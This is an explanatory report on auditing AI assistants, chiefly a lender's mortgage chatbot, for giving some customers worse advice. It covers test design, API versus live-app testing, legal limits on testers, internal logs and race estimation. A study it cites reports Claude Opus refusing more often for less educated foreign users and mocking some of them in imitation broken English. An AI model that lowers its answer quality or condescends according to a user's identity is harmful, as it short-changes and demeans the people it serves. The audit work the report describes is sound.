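If the 90 disagreements in the worked example had split 45 to 45, the interval would run from −3.1 to 3.1 points. The auditor could conclude that the gap was below 4 points, but not below 3. The audit would need about 1,700 scenarios to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 3 points when there is truly no gap. Ruling out all but a small gap can therefore take more work than detecting a sizable one.

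The margin should depend on the harm. If half of customers follow the assistant and the right recommendation is worth $4,500, as in the earlier refinancing calculation, each point of the gap costs customers in the worse-off group an average of $22.50. A 3-point margin would therefore allow a loss of up to $675,000 across 10,000 of them. A regulator may consider that loss material even if the lender doesn't, so the report should give the margin in dollars as well as points.

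Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the gaps in Lukk's study of charitable aid. That was appropriate for testing whether his result applied elsewhere, but it does not establish how much harm is acceptable in lending. Their first hiring rankings were too few to rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions. After adding 12,000 ranked places, they could show that any penalty was below 0.052. They disclose that they decided to add them after seeing the first estimate.

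### What an audit report should state

The table lists the minimum contents of a report, with example entries from the invented audit of the lender's assistant. Without the items in the left column, a reader cannot tell a real gap from a flaw in the test.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Product tested | Model version, dates, randomness setting, and whether requests went through the API or the lender's app |
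| Cues | Twenty names per group; how often the model identified the group; results for each cue |
| Scenarios | 500 independent scenarios, one pair each; who wrote and checked them |
| Scoring | The rubric; two advisers who did not know the customer; how often they agreed |
| Missing answers | Refusals and unusable answers for each customer |
| Noise floor | 18% for customer A, and the matching figure for customer B |
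| Result | 60 scenarios failed only B and 30 failed only A; gap of 6 points (95% interval 2.3 to 9.7) |
| Sensitivity | Minimum detectable difference of 5.3 points; smallest planted disparity that the audit recovered |
| Equivalence margin | 3 points, or $67.50 per customer, set before the test |
| Comparisons | All 20 planned comparisons, the method of correction, and any later additions |

The entry on missing answers matters because an assistant that refuses everyone equally would otherwise look fair. The auditor should also keep every request and answer in full. Young and Matthews published every response from their pain audit, so anyone who disputes their scoring can redo it.

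## Testing the live product from outside

Most of the audits described so far sent requests to a model through its API, but the test of ChatGPT Health used the public website. An API test bypasses everything that Rosa's lender has added to the model, and an outsider usually cannot tell which model the lender uses. The lender may still run last year's version, or send simple questions to a small model and hard ones to a larger one.

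An API test can miss a gap that the lender's software creates, or find one that the software removes. Suppose the model alone often leaves out the break-even time for customers with Hispanic names. If the lender's software calculates that time and inserts it into every answer about refinancing, no customer will see the gap.

### Comparing the website with the API

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, measured how well an API can substitute for the product people use. In September 2026 they took 117 real users' requests for shopping advice and sent each one three times to each of two public websites, ChatGPT and Gemini. Their software sent the identical request to the same company's API typically within a fifth of a second of the website's answer arriving. This produced 702 pairs of requests.

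They then compared the sources displayed with each answer. The overlap is the number of web domains in both answers divided by the number in either. If each answer cites three domains and they share one, the overlap is one in five, or 20%. The average overlap was 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. In 60.9% of the ChatGPT pairs and 43.4% of the Gemini pairs, the two answers shared no domains.

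These figures need a baseline, because both products also change their sources when a request is repeated. Two answers from the ChatGPT website, a few hours apart, shared 26.0% of their domains on average, and two answers from its API shared 37.9%. For Gemini, the figures were 29.8% and 43.0%. If the website and the API were the same system, their overlap should be at least in that range, since the paired requests were almost simultaneous. The website and API therefore do differ, but by much less than comparing the 12.0% overlap with 100% would suggest.

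ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often than its website did, and the website cited technology magazines more often. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its website to cite YouTube. If the same happens with mortgage questions, an API audit could test advice drawn from lenders' own pages while customers get advice drawn from consumer journalism.

The study cannot explain the difference. The ChatGPT website did not show visitors without an account which model had answered. When the researchers asked, ChatGPT named GPT-5.6 Luna, the model they were using through the API, but they could not verify this.

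None of this shows that the website or the API gives better advice. Two answers can cite different reviews and recommend the same phone. The displayed sources also don't reliably show what shaped an answer, because ChatGPT's API retrieved about 37 pages per request and cited about three. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared the products that different consumer assistants recommended, but not those recommended by an assistant's website and its API. They also sent every request as an anonymous visitor in the Netherlands, so they did not measure whether some customers get worse advice than others.

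Given this finding, an auditor comparing Claire's and Rosa's advice can't assume that a gap measured through the API is the same in the app. The gap could still be the same, even though the answers differ, if whatever separates the API from the app affects both customers equally. The auditor could check this by running the test in both places, but would need a lot of data. With the figures from the worked example (18% of pairs disagreeing), an auditor who ran 500 scenarios through the API and 100 in the app could reliably detect a difference between the two gaps only if it were about 13 points or more. Even with 500 in each, the difference would have to be about 7.5 points or more.

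Auditors save time by using the API to search for gaps and the app to confirm them. An auditor who finds a 6-point gap through the API can test that single comparison in the app with about 390 scenarios, or 780 requests. At three minutes per request, one person could type them all in 39 hours.

### A dialect test inside the Amazon app

Researchers first found some of the largest quality gaps by testing models outside any product. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short user biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. The biographies varied in the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models tested were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers than with no biography.

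Claude Opus, then a new model, had the worst results. On school science questions it scored 95.6% without a biography, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in the same comparison. Claude Opus also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. Of its refusals to less educated users, 44% were condescending or mocking. When one such user asked how to invest and be sure of beating inflation, it replied in imitation broken English that the question was beyond its understanding.

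Those models are long out of date, and the biographies were caricatures. One introduced Alexei, from a "small village in Russia", who fishes and repairs old cars. Few customers begin a question this way. Zhou and colleagues tested 34 newer models with more realistic writing and found much smaller effects of weak English, though on different tasks. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that a memory feature can put similar facts about a user before every question. Only a test of a given product can establish whether that lowers the quality of its answers.

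Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, ran such a test on Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app. They started with questions that Amazon had suggested to shoppers or said shoppers were asking, such as whether a coffee maker was easy to clean. A rule-based program rewrote each question in five dialects: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers then made each version less formal in steps, removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, then adding typos. With the standard English versions included, they had 720 prompts, 30 for each combination of dialect and formality.

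They typed all 720 into the app by hand and scored each answer in two ways. An answer was *unsure* if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed to lack access to the information. It was *incorrect* if it contained a false statement or, for a question about a specific product, did not point to the relevant text on the product's page.

Rufus gave unsure answers significantly more often to prompts in Indian or Singaporean English than to prompts in standard English. It gave incorrect answers significantly more often for those two dialects and for African American English. Typos made the results worse, particularly in the dialect prompts.

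Much of the problem came from a single grammatical feature, which gave Amazon something specific to fix. African American and Singaporean English often omit the verb "to be", as in "this jacket machine washable?" When a question about a specific product included the verb, Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time (6 of 108 prompts). When the verb was missing, it searched for other products instead of answering 69% of the time (25 of 36). The 69% is imprecise because the 36 prompts are variants of a smaller number of questions, but chance could hardly explain a difference this large.

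The program's rules did not always produce realistic dialect. Many of the Chicano English prompts were identical to the standard ones, and the researchers discarded some Appalachian prompts that had changed too much to keep their meaning. They say their results are evidence of bias against text in a dialect, which is weaker than evidence of bias against the people who speak it. Asking real speakers to write the questions would be better but more expensive.

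As a shortcut, Harvey and colleagues also built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and a system prompt that someone had posted online as Amazon's, then sent it 1,620 prompts through the API. On the prompts that both received, the copy and the real Rufus matched more than 90% of the time on whether an answer expressed uncertainty. A poor copy could match that often. If the real Rufus expressed uncertainty in only 5% of its answers, a copy that never did would match it 95% of the time. The copy also had no access to Amazon's catalog, so the researchers could not score its answers as correct or incorrect, and could not have used it to find the failure that sent shoppers to the wrong jackets.

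Harvey and colleagues advise against relying on a copy of the product unless the auditor knows the underlying model and the system prompt, but an outsider testing a bank's assistant will rarely know either.

### What a tester meets at a bank, insurer or clinic

Anyone can open an Amazon account and ask about a jacket, but an assistant that discusses a customer's own mortgage is behind a bank login. US banks must verify a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before they open an account, and the 500 invented customers of an API audit could not pass that check. Some companies offer an assistant that testers can use freely without logging in, but it is a different product because it has no access to account data and may have different instructions.

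A tester also has to avoid making a false application. Asking whether refinancing is a good idea is not an application, but a chat can turn into one. If the assistant offers to check the customer's rate, then asks for their income and permission to run a credit check, a tester who supplies invented finances may be committing a crime. False statements in an insurance application or claim can be fraud under state law. The tester should therefore decide beforehand at which step to stop.

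In a clinic, the larger danger is to other people. If a tester invents chest pain, a nurse might call back or send an ambulance, and symptoms invented in a real patient's portal could stay in that patient's medical record. A tester should not send emergency scenarios to a live clinical service unless the provider has agreed and arranged for staff to recognize them.

When an assistant has memory, auditors have to choose between control and realism. Harvey and colleagues opened a new Amazon account and cleared the chat history after every question. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a fresh browser profile for each chatbot request and did not log in. Both procedures keep the answers independent, but they also remove any gap in advice that depends on what the assistant remembers. An auditor who suspects that a stored note about an old overdraft is making Rosa's advice worse has to test accounts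 with a history and should record what each history contains.

Companies can update a live assistant without telling anyone. Suppose an auditor asks all of Claire's questions in the first week and all of Rosa's in the second, and an update between them lowers the share of good answers from 84% to 78%. The auditor would report a 6-point gap that does not exist. To avoid this, the auditor can send the two requests in each pair close together and randomize which goes first. The auditor can also repeat a few fixed questions every day and watch for a sudden change in the answers.

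Limits on the number of requests restrict what an outsider can learn. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested only 117 of their 2,528 real requests for commercial advice, partly because collecting answers from consumer websites is difficult. They used a browser tool that websites are less likely to block and sent their requests through home internet connections in the Netherlands. A bank may treat the same behavior as an attack, freeze the account and call the police.

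### Terms of service and computer-crime law

Many companies' terms of service forbid automated access, false information or both. Harvey and colleagues typed their questions by hand, asked only questions that Amazon had published, and believe they broke no terms. An auditor who used invented identities or software to test a bank's assistant could not assume that the audit complied with the bank's terms.

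The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. A company can also sue under it, usually if it has lost at least $5,000. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service violated the Act.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating profiles of fictitious job seekers and posting fictitious jobs. This would have broken the sites' terms, so they asked a federal court in Washington, D.C. to rule that prosecuting them would violate their right to free speech. The court did not decide that question because it found that breaking a consumer website's terms does not in itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The judge reasoned that website terms are long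 and change often, and that treating a breach as a crime would let private companies decide what counts as a crime. The ruling favors auditors, but a trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act the following year in *Van Buren v. United States*. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database, which he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not violated the Act. It asked whether the gates to a computer, or to particular files on it, are up or down for that person. Someone who may open a file does not break the Act by opening it for a bad reason. In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether contracts and policies can count too.

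In an audit of a bank's assistant, access depends on the login. If Rosa logs in to her own account and asks a question at an auditor's request, her access is authorized, whatever her reason for asking. An auditor who opens an account with forged documents gains access by deception, and neither decision offers much protection for that. The law is less clear if Rosa gives the auditor her password and the auditor's software logs in for her. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company that used its customers' logins with their permission violated the CFAA by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. It is therefore safer for customers to type the questions themselves.

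The Justice Department's 2022 policy on CFAA charges reduces the criminal risk further. Under the policy, creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough to justify federal charges. Discrimination testers do something close to this, but the list does not mention banks, and a later administration can withdraw the policy. The policy separately protects good-faith security research, but that protection covers searching for security flaws, not biased advice.

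Companies can still sue for breach of contract. Verfassungsblog's *Using the DSA to Study Platforms* (2025) describes how X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for millions of dollars under contract and anti-hacking law after the center used automatically collected data to document hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, and X appealed. According to the article, US researchers know a single letter from a company's lawyers might force them to abandon a project, and universities often refuse to approve such research.

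A bank would struggle to show that a few hundred test questions had cost it much money, but it could more easily close the accounts involved. Closing them would end the researcher's test, and a customer who took part may lose the account that receives her wages.

### Proposals for a safe harbor

A *safe harbor* is a rule or promise that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which asked AI developers to commit not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers study a model's safety in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. Protecting accounts matters because a developer can end a study by suspending them, without going to court. Some developers already gave selected researchers special access, but a company that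 chooses its own critics can favor friendly ones, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies help decide who qualifies.

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which US senators first proposed in 2021, would give legal protection to researchers who automatically collect public information from large social media platforms and follow privacy rules. It would not help much with testing a bank's assistant, which shows each answer only to the customer who asked.

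Companies object that attackers could pose as researchers, and that testing can expose other customers' data or slow down the service. These objections are stronger for security tests, in which testers try to break a system, than for advice tests, in which auditors ask ordinary questions at an ordinary pace. A bank could accept advice tests at little risk if auditors registered in advance, used only accounts whose owners had agreed, and stayed within a daily limit. But registration would reveal which accounts the auditors were using, and the bank could then give those accounts better answers.

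A promise from OpenAI would not bind a bank that builds its assistant on an OpenAI model, because the bank has its own terms. The bank's own promise could not rule out prosecution for a false loan application, because only the government decides whether to prosecute.

### Workable routes

Auditors can avoid most of these problems by recruiting real customers to log in to their own accounts and copy out or record the answers. This tests the actual product, including its memory. But each account has a fixed name, balance and history. An auditor cannot change the name on Rosa's account to see whether the advice changes, and a real customer like Claire would be a poor match for her.

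The auditor can still randomize how customers write. Each customer could send the same question in standard English and in hesitant English, in random order, clearing the chat in between. If 200 customers did this for two questions each, the auditor would have 400 pairs of answers, though these would provide somewhat less information than 400 pairs from different people. Paying each customer $40 would cost $8,000, excluding recruitment and expert scoring.

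Customers can also donate their past chats. ChatGPT lets users export their history, and people in the EU have a general right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Donated chats show what customers asked and what they were told, with no risk that the assistant recognized a test. But different people ask different questions, so a difference in answer quality between groups may come from the questions, as it partly did in the investment study by Choukhmane and colleagues. Donors are also unlikely to be typical customers. The two public collections of chats from which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues drew their requests overrepresent people interested in technology.

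Donated chats are most useful as raw material for scenarios. An auditor can take a real mortgage question, remove the details that identify the donor, and send it under different names wherever testing is allowed. Removing these details takes care, because a chat may contain an address, an account number and facts about a spouse who never agreed to share them.

A company can create test accounts for an auditor, with invented customers who differ only in name. Of these routes, only this one lets an outsider run a large paired test of the complete assistant with full control over names and finances. It requires the company's trust and cooperation, and the contract may let the company block publication. The auditor also has to check that the test accounts reach the same system as real ones, for example by having a few dozen consenting customers ask some of the same questions on the same day.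 This would reveal an obvious difference, such as a missing filter, but not a small one.

A regulator could run test accounts without the company knowing which ones they are. US agencies have sent testers into bank branches, and Britain's financial regulator has used mystery shoppers to check investment advice. Opening accounts for fictitious people is harder, because the law requires banks to verify customers' identities. The regulator would have to arrange an exception, perhaps with a few senior staff at the bank, or recruit real people. It can also demand the company's internal records, which may be a faster way to find out whether some customers get worse advice.

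| Route | Cost | Realism | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consenting customers | High: recruitment, pay and scoring for every answer | High, but names and finances are fixed | Low if customers type truthful questions themselves; higher if software uses their passwords |
| Donated chats | Moderate: mostly removing personal details and scoring | High for the conversations, but no matched pairs | Mainly privacy law |
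| Company test accounts | Low per request once they exist | High if they reach the live system and get no special treatment | Low, but the contract may restrict publication |
| Regulator test accounts | High: staff time and special arrangements for identity checks | High if the company cannot recognize them | Lowest, within the regulator's powers |

A university would probably start with donated chats and consenting customers, since it needs permission only from the people taking part. A group that plans to sue would also benefit from working with consenting customers, because it needs a plaintiff with standing.

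### ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

EU law gives researchers a right of access that US law lacks, but only to the largest online services. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web to answer requests. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

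The designation may not cover everything ChatGPT does. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is based on the search function's 159.1 million users, and that many conversations never involve a search. They think the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission has not settled this. If Rosa lived in Madrid and asked ChatGPT about refinancing, researchers' right to study the answer might depend on whether ChatGPT had searched the web to produce it.

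Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. The more powerful one gives vetted researchers access to data that a company holds internally. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), they must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their project must study a risk to society listed in the DSA, such as discrimination, weak consumer protection or harm to public health. A study of whether ChatGPT gives some groups worse medical or financial advice should therefore qualify.

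The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what researchers can request, including the data a service uses to personalize its recommendations, the results of tests of new features, and logs of changes to content moderation systems. The personalization data could show what ChatGPT had stored about a user before it answered, which no outside test can reveal. A company's commercial interests do not automatically justify a refusal, though they may lead to stricter conditions on access. The records will often not state a user's ethnicity, so researchers would have to infer it or ask users who agree to take part.

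The process is slow and strict. A national regulator decides on each application, normally within 80 working days. For ChatGPT, this is the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. An application filed in early January 2027 would normally get an answer around the end of April. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the system opened in October 2025. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 on five of seven points, including insufficient proof of the researchers' status and data security, although two team members had taken part in a pilot of the process. By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, most of them for social media data, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

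The second route requires no formal vetting by a regulator and is open to nonprofit groups as well as academics. It covers data that is "publicly accessible" in a service's interface. Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025) argues that a company cannot cancel this right of access through its terms of service, and the Commission has taken a similar position against X, AliExpress and Temu. The Commission fined X €120 million on three grounds, one of which was restricting researchers' access to public data.

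This right suits social media better than chatbots. A post on X exists before the researcher collects it, but ChatGPT writes its answer only when someone asks. A researcher could argue that answers anyone can get without an account are publicly accessible, and that researchers may therefore use software to collect them in bulk. The argument is much weaker for answers that draw on a user's private history, which are the most likely to differ between Claire and Rosa.

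The DSA's access rules do not cover a bank's own assistant. They apply only to designated search engines and platforms, and an assistant that answers from the bank's rate sheets neither searches the web at large nor publishes users' posts. Buying the model from OpenAI would not change that, because the Commission designated ChatGPT, not products that other companies build with OpenAI's models. Verfassungsblog suggests that the DSA may eventually lead courts to interpret copyright, contract and privacy law more favourably for other research too. Until then, a researcher studying what the bank's assistant tells Rosa in Madrid needs the bank's permission, a regulator's help or Rosa's cooperation.

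## Evidence from inside the company

Rosa's lender holds most of the evidence that an outside tester struggles to collect. It has the instructions it gave the assistant, every customer's conversations, and mortgage records showing what those customers did next.

| What the lender holds | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the assistant | What the company wanted it to do | Whether the model obeyed, and with which customers |
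| Version history | Which model, instructions and documents were live when Rosa asked | Which of several changes on the same day caused a gap |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the search found the page on fee reductions for Claire but not for Rosa | Whether the model would have used the page |
| Conversation logs | The exact advice, and how many customers received it | Why the answers differed |
| Internal test results | What the company knew, and when | Anything the tests did not cover |
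| Complaints | That the company had a warning | How common the problem is, since customers who never notice it do not complain |
| Later outcomes | Who refinanced, and what the others lost | Whether the advice caused the decision |

The instructions and the emails about them are the most direct evidence of intent. If an email shows that the lender told the assistant to play down refinancing to protect the lender's income from 7% loans, a regulator hardly needs a statistical test to show what the lender wanted. It would still need the logs to find out whether the assistant followed the instruction more often with some customers than with others.

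The other records are hard to interpret without the version history. A log from March shows what the assistant told Rosa under March's instructions, but asking the same question in September may test a different version of the assistant. If the lender saved only the text of the chat, nobody can find out which documents or stored notes the model was given.

### When groups ask different questions

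Scoring the logged answers and comparing the average for each group can show a gap even when the assistant treats everyone alike, because the groups may ask different questions. Suppose the assistant gives good answers to 95% of simple questions, such as when a payment is due, and to 75% of questions about refinancing, whoever asks. In group A, 70% of questions are simple and the rest are about refinancing, while in group B only 40% are simple. Group A then gets good answers 89% of the time and group B 83% of the time, and the 6-point gap comes entirely from the mix of questions. A different mix could also hide a real gap.

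Comparing answers within each type of question removes only part of the problem, because two customers who ask about refinancing may still differ in how much they tell the assistant. The first answer also affects what the customer asks next. If the assistant discourages Rosa in its first reply and she closes the app, her log contains one short, polite exchange, while Claire's contains ten detailed ones.

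### Replaying a conversation under another name

In a *log replay*, the company takes a real customer's message, changes only the cue to the customer's identity, and generates the answer again. Both versions of the message contain the same question, so differences in what customers ask cannot explain a difference between the answers.

OpenAI's researchers tested whether ChatGPT, which can store a user's name and use it in later chats, answers differently depending on that name. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) generated new answers to 1.1 million English messages from paying users as if the users had other first names. They found no significant differences by gender or race in qualities such as accuracy and clarity. They also counted pairs of answers that matched a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor,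 and subtracted the pairs that reversed it, following the same logic as the net gap in housing tests. The net rate for gender was below 0.1% across random messages, but one older model exceeded 2% when users asked it to write a story.

The method is more useful to a lender than the result, because these models are now old and few of the messages resembled a mortgage question. Another language model did the scoring, and its scores matched human ratings less closely on race than on gender. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the messages are private.

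Eloundou and colleagues replayed only the first message of each chat. If the new name changes the first answer, the user's second message may no longer make sense as a reply to it. A lender could test later answers by keeping the earlier conversation fixed and regenerating only the next answer. But the assistant would have written the earlier answers for the original name, so the test could miss a gap that builds up over several turns.

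To replay its refinancing conversations, the lender would draw a random sample of opening messages and restore the model, instructions and documents in use at the time. It would change the customer's name wherever it appears, including in stored notes, and keep the balance, interest rate and income the same. People who cannot see the name would then score the answers to both versions. Because the lender doesn't need to invent scenarios, it can use a large sample. With 3,000 messages and the 18% rate of disagreement from the earlier worked example, the minimum detectable difference would be about 2.2 percentage points, but the scorers would have to read 6,000 answers.

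A company can replay a whole conversation if the model only has to judge it rather than take part in it. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 transcripts from real contact centers, where models now grade the work of human agents. When they changed details that should not matter, such as the agent's name, religion or past scores, the models reversed between 5.4% and 13.0% of their yes-or-no verdicts. These rates count reversals in both directions, so they don't show which agents lost out, but they do suggest that a lender should be careful about using a model to grade its own chat logs.

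Replay changes only the name, so it misses gaps caused by how different groups write or what they ask about, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. To find out whether hesitant English leads to worse advice, the lender would need a second replay that keeps the name and rewrites the message.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

An auditor needs to know customers' race to compare real customers' complaints or outcomes, but not to replay messages, because the auditor chooses the names used in them. Rosa's lender may have this information, because mortgage lenders ask applicants for it. Other lenders mostly do not ask. According to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), those lenders' standard substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the CFPB endorsed in a 2014 paper.

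BISG combines two sets of census figures, the racial makeup of people with a given surname and the racial makeup of each neighborhood:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. One of them lives in a neighborhood that is 60% Black and 30% white, while the country is 12% Black and 60% white. Black people are five times as common in the neighborhood as nationally, and white people are half as common. The weights are 40 × 5 = 200 for Black and 60 × 0.5 = 30 for white, so the probability that this person is Black is 200/230, or 87%. For someone with the same surname in a neighborhood that is 3% Black and 90% white, the same calculation gives 10%.

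The formula assumes that, within each racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. Even when that is true, the formula will be wrong about many individuals, such as a Black homeowner in the second neighborhood.

Mislabeling customers' race or ethnicity usually shrinks the measured gap. Suppose the assistant gives good advice to 84% of white customers and 78% of Hispanic customers. If 80% of the customers labeled Hispanic really are Hispanic, and 5% of those labeled white are too, the measured rates will be 79.2% for the group labeled Hispanic and 83.7% for the group labeled white. The real gap of 6 points will appear as 4.5. Labeling errors can also enlarge a gap, because they vary by neighborhood. If the assistant gives worse advice to everyone in poor neighborhoods, and the method labels too many of the people there as Black, part of the effect of poverty will look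 like an effect of race.

BISG estimates only race and ethnicity. Lenders can guess sex from first names, but they have no similar method for disability or most other protected characteristics.

Errors in inferring customers' ethnicity matter less for an assistant that reacts to names than for a loan officer who meets customers in person, because the assistant's input also contains only what Rosa's name and messages suggest about her ethnicity. Grouping customers by surname alone may therefore be the best way to look for disparate treatment. But whether Hispanic customers as a group were harmed depends on who is actually Hispanic.

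### An audit with a lender's own records

Researchers rarely get the data that a lender used to make its decisions. For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) obtained it from a large US online lending platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. The data covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, with every monthly repayment and all the variables in the platform's risk model. The platform had estimated each borrower's race with BISG and sex from first names.

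The main test compares a lender's profits across groups of borrowers. If the lender sets each interest rate correctly for the borrower's risk, it should earn about the same return from every group. A higher return from one group suggests that its members paid too much for the risk they posed.

The platform earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. On this measure, the platform overcharged women relative to men and undercharged Black borrowers relative to the other three groups.

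The researchers then tested other explanations. Caution by the lender would have produced the opposite pattern, because a cautious lender might demand a higher return on riskier loans, and Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest groups. To check whether some groups had accepted only the best offers, the researchers used later applications to estimate what would have happened if everyone had accepted the first offer, and the gaps remained.

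The most likely cause is that the platform misjudged risk. It withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same variables, without race or sex. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's records also suggest that it misjudged risk, because among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

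The verdict on the platform depends on the measure of fairness:

| Measure | Women compared with men | Black borrowers compared with white borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use sex or race? | No, so it passes | No, so it passes |
| Average interest rate | Probably looks favorable to women | Probably looks unfavorable to Black borrowers |
| Interest rate for people with identical data | No gap | No gap |
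| Return on the loans | Women overcharged | Black borrowers undercharged |

The second row is inferred from the platform's profit targets, which rose with estimated risk and were higher for men and Black borrowers. An auditor who looked only at average rates could therefore accuse the platform of overcharging Black borrowers and miss that it was overcharging women.

Adding race and sex to the researchers' model corrected the errors. Using that model to make lending decisions would lower the approval rate by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and raise it by 1.5 points for women. It would also be disparate treatment, which ECOA forbids. Coots and colleagues argue that the existing gaps could be unlawful disparate impact, but they wrote before the 2026 change to Regulation B.

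The profit measure fits the idea of a fair price better than the other measures, but it covers only loans that the platform made. A lender that turned away half of its creditworthy Black applicants and priced the remaining loans correctly would pass. Using estimates of borrowers' race may also hide part of the gap.

### From loan prices to advice

The platform's model was not given race or sex, but its prices still fitted some groups worse than others. Likewise, a lender that removes names from all its assistant's inputs could still give some groups worse advice.

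The profit test is harder to transfer. The lender could look at customers who asked about refinancing but kept their old loans, and calculate how much each would have saved by refinancing. If those with names like Rosa's would have saved $120 a month on average and those with names like Claire's $60, the assistant may have discouraged the first group too readily.

But the averages could also differ even if the assistant applies the same standard to everyone. Suppose it advises anyone who would save less than $150 a month to wait. If most of Rosa's group would save $120 and most of Claire's would save $60, the missed savings differ because the groups' loans differ. Economists call this problem *inframarginality*. The profit test largely avoids it because a lender can adjust each interest rate until a risky loan and a safe one earn the same expected return, but advice has no price to adjust.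 The missed savings are therefore a reason to replay those conversations, but they don't prove a gap.

Repayment records also exist for every loan, while a customer who never refinanced may have ignored the assistant. Checking whether she opened an application soon after the chat gives the lender some evidence of whether the assistant influenced her, but not proof.

### How lenders test themselves

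For decades, US lenders have run programs to detect discrimination in their credit models. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside suppliers and regulators about these programs. Everyone they interviewed at a lender subject to the law described a dedicated fair-lending team. The teams typically rank models by risk, check the inputs for protected characteristics and close proxies, and compare outcomes between groups for the riskiest models. If they find a gap, they look for a model that performs about as well with less disparity.

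The interviewees said that firms test for bias more because of regulatory supervision than because of lawsuits. A lawyer at one institution said that it worries more about regulators "because we go through fair lending exams all the time". Most testing covered only race and sex, because firms believed that regulators were satisfied with that. An interviewee who knew the insurance industry had not seen regular bias testing there and thought insurers would start only if someone required it.

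When a lender found a less discriminatory model, business executives decided whether to use it, and some firms rejected any alternative that performed even slightly worse. Many firms also barred a model's developers from seeing racial data or the results of the bias tests. One engineer described developers who learned only that they had to change the model, not what was wrong with it.

The accounts come from people who agreed to talk, and the study included no small lenders or state regulators. The accounts also describe practice before the federal retreat from disparate impact. Still, interviewees in different jobs agreed that examinations are important, and some openly criticized their own employers.

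A program for credit models would miss much of what can go wrong with an assistant. The most common remedy in the interviews was to remove one input at a time and retrain the model. An assistant's main input is whatever the customer types, so there is no list of variables to check or shorten. The teams' practice of documenting their decisions would work better for assistants. Before launching a model with a known disparity, a lender often writes a memo that lists the test results, the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. An investigator who obtained a similar memo for an assistant would learn what the lender knew and what it chose not to fix.

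### What examiners can demand

Bank examiners can visit a lender, read its records, question its staff and tell it to fix a problem, even without a complaint or any suspicion of wrongdoing. The CFPB examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets and nonbank mortgage companies of any size. Other federal agencies examine smaller banks. Federal banking agencies can also examine services that outside companies perform for a bank, which could include supplying its AI assistant. An examiner could therefore ask Rosa's lender for its system prompts, a sample of logs and a replay of that sample under other names.

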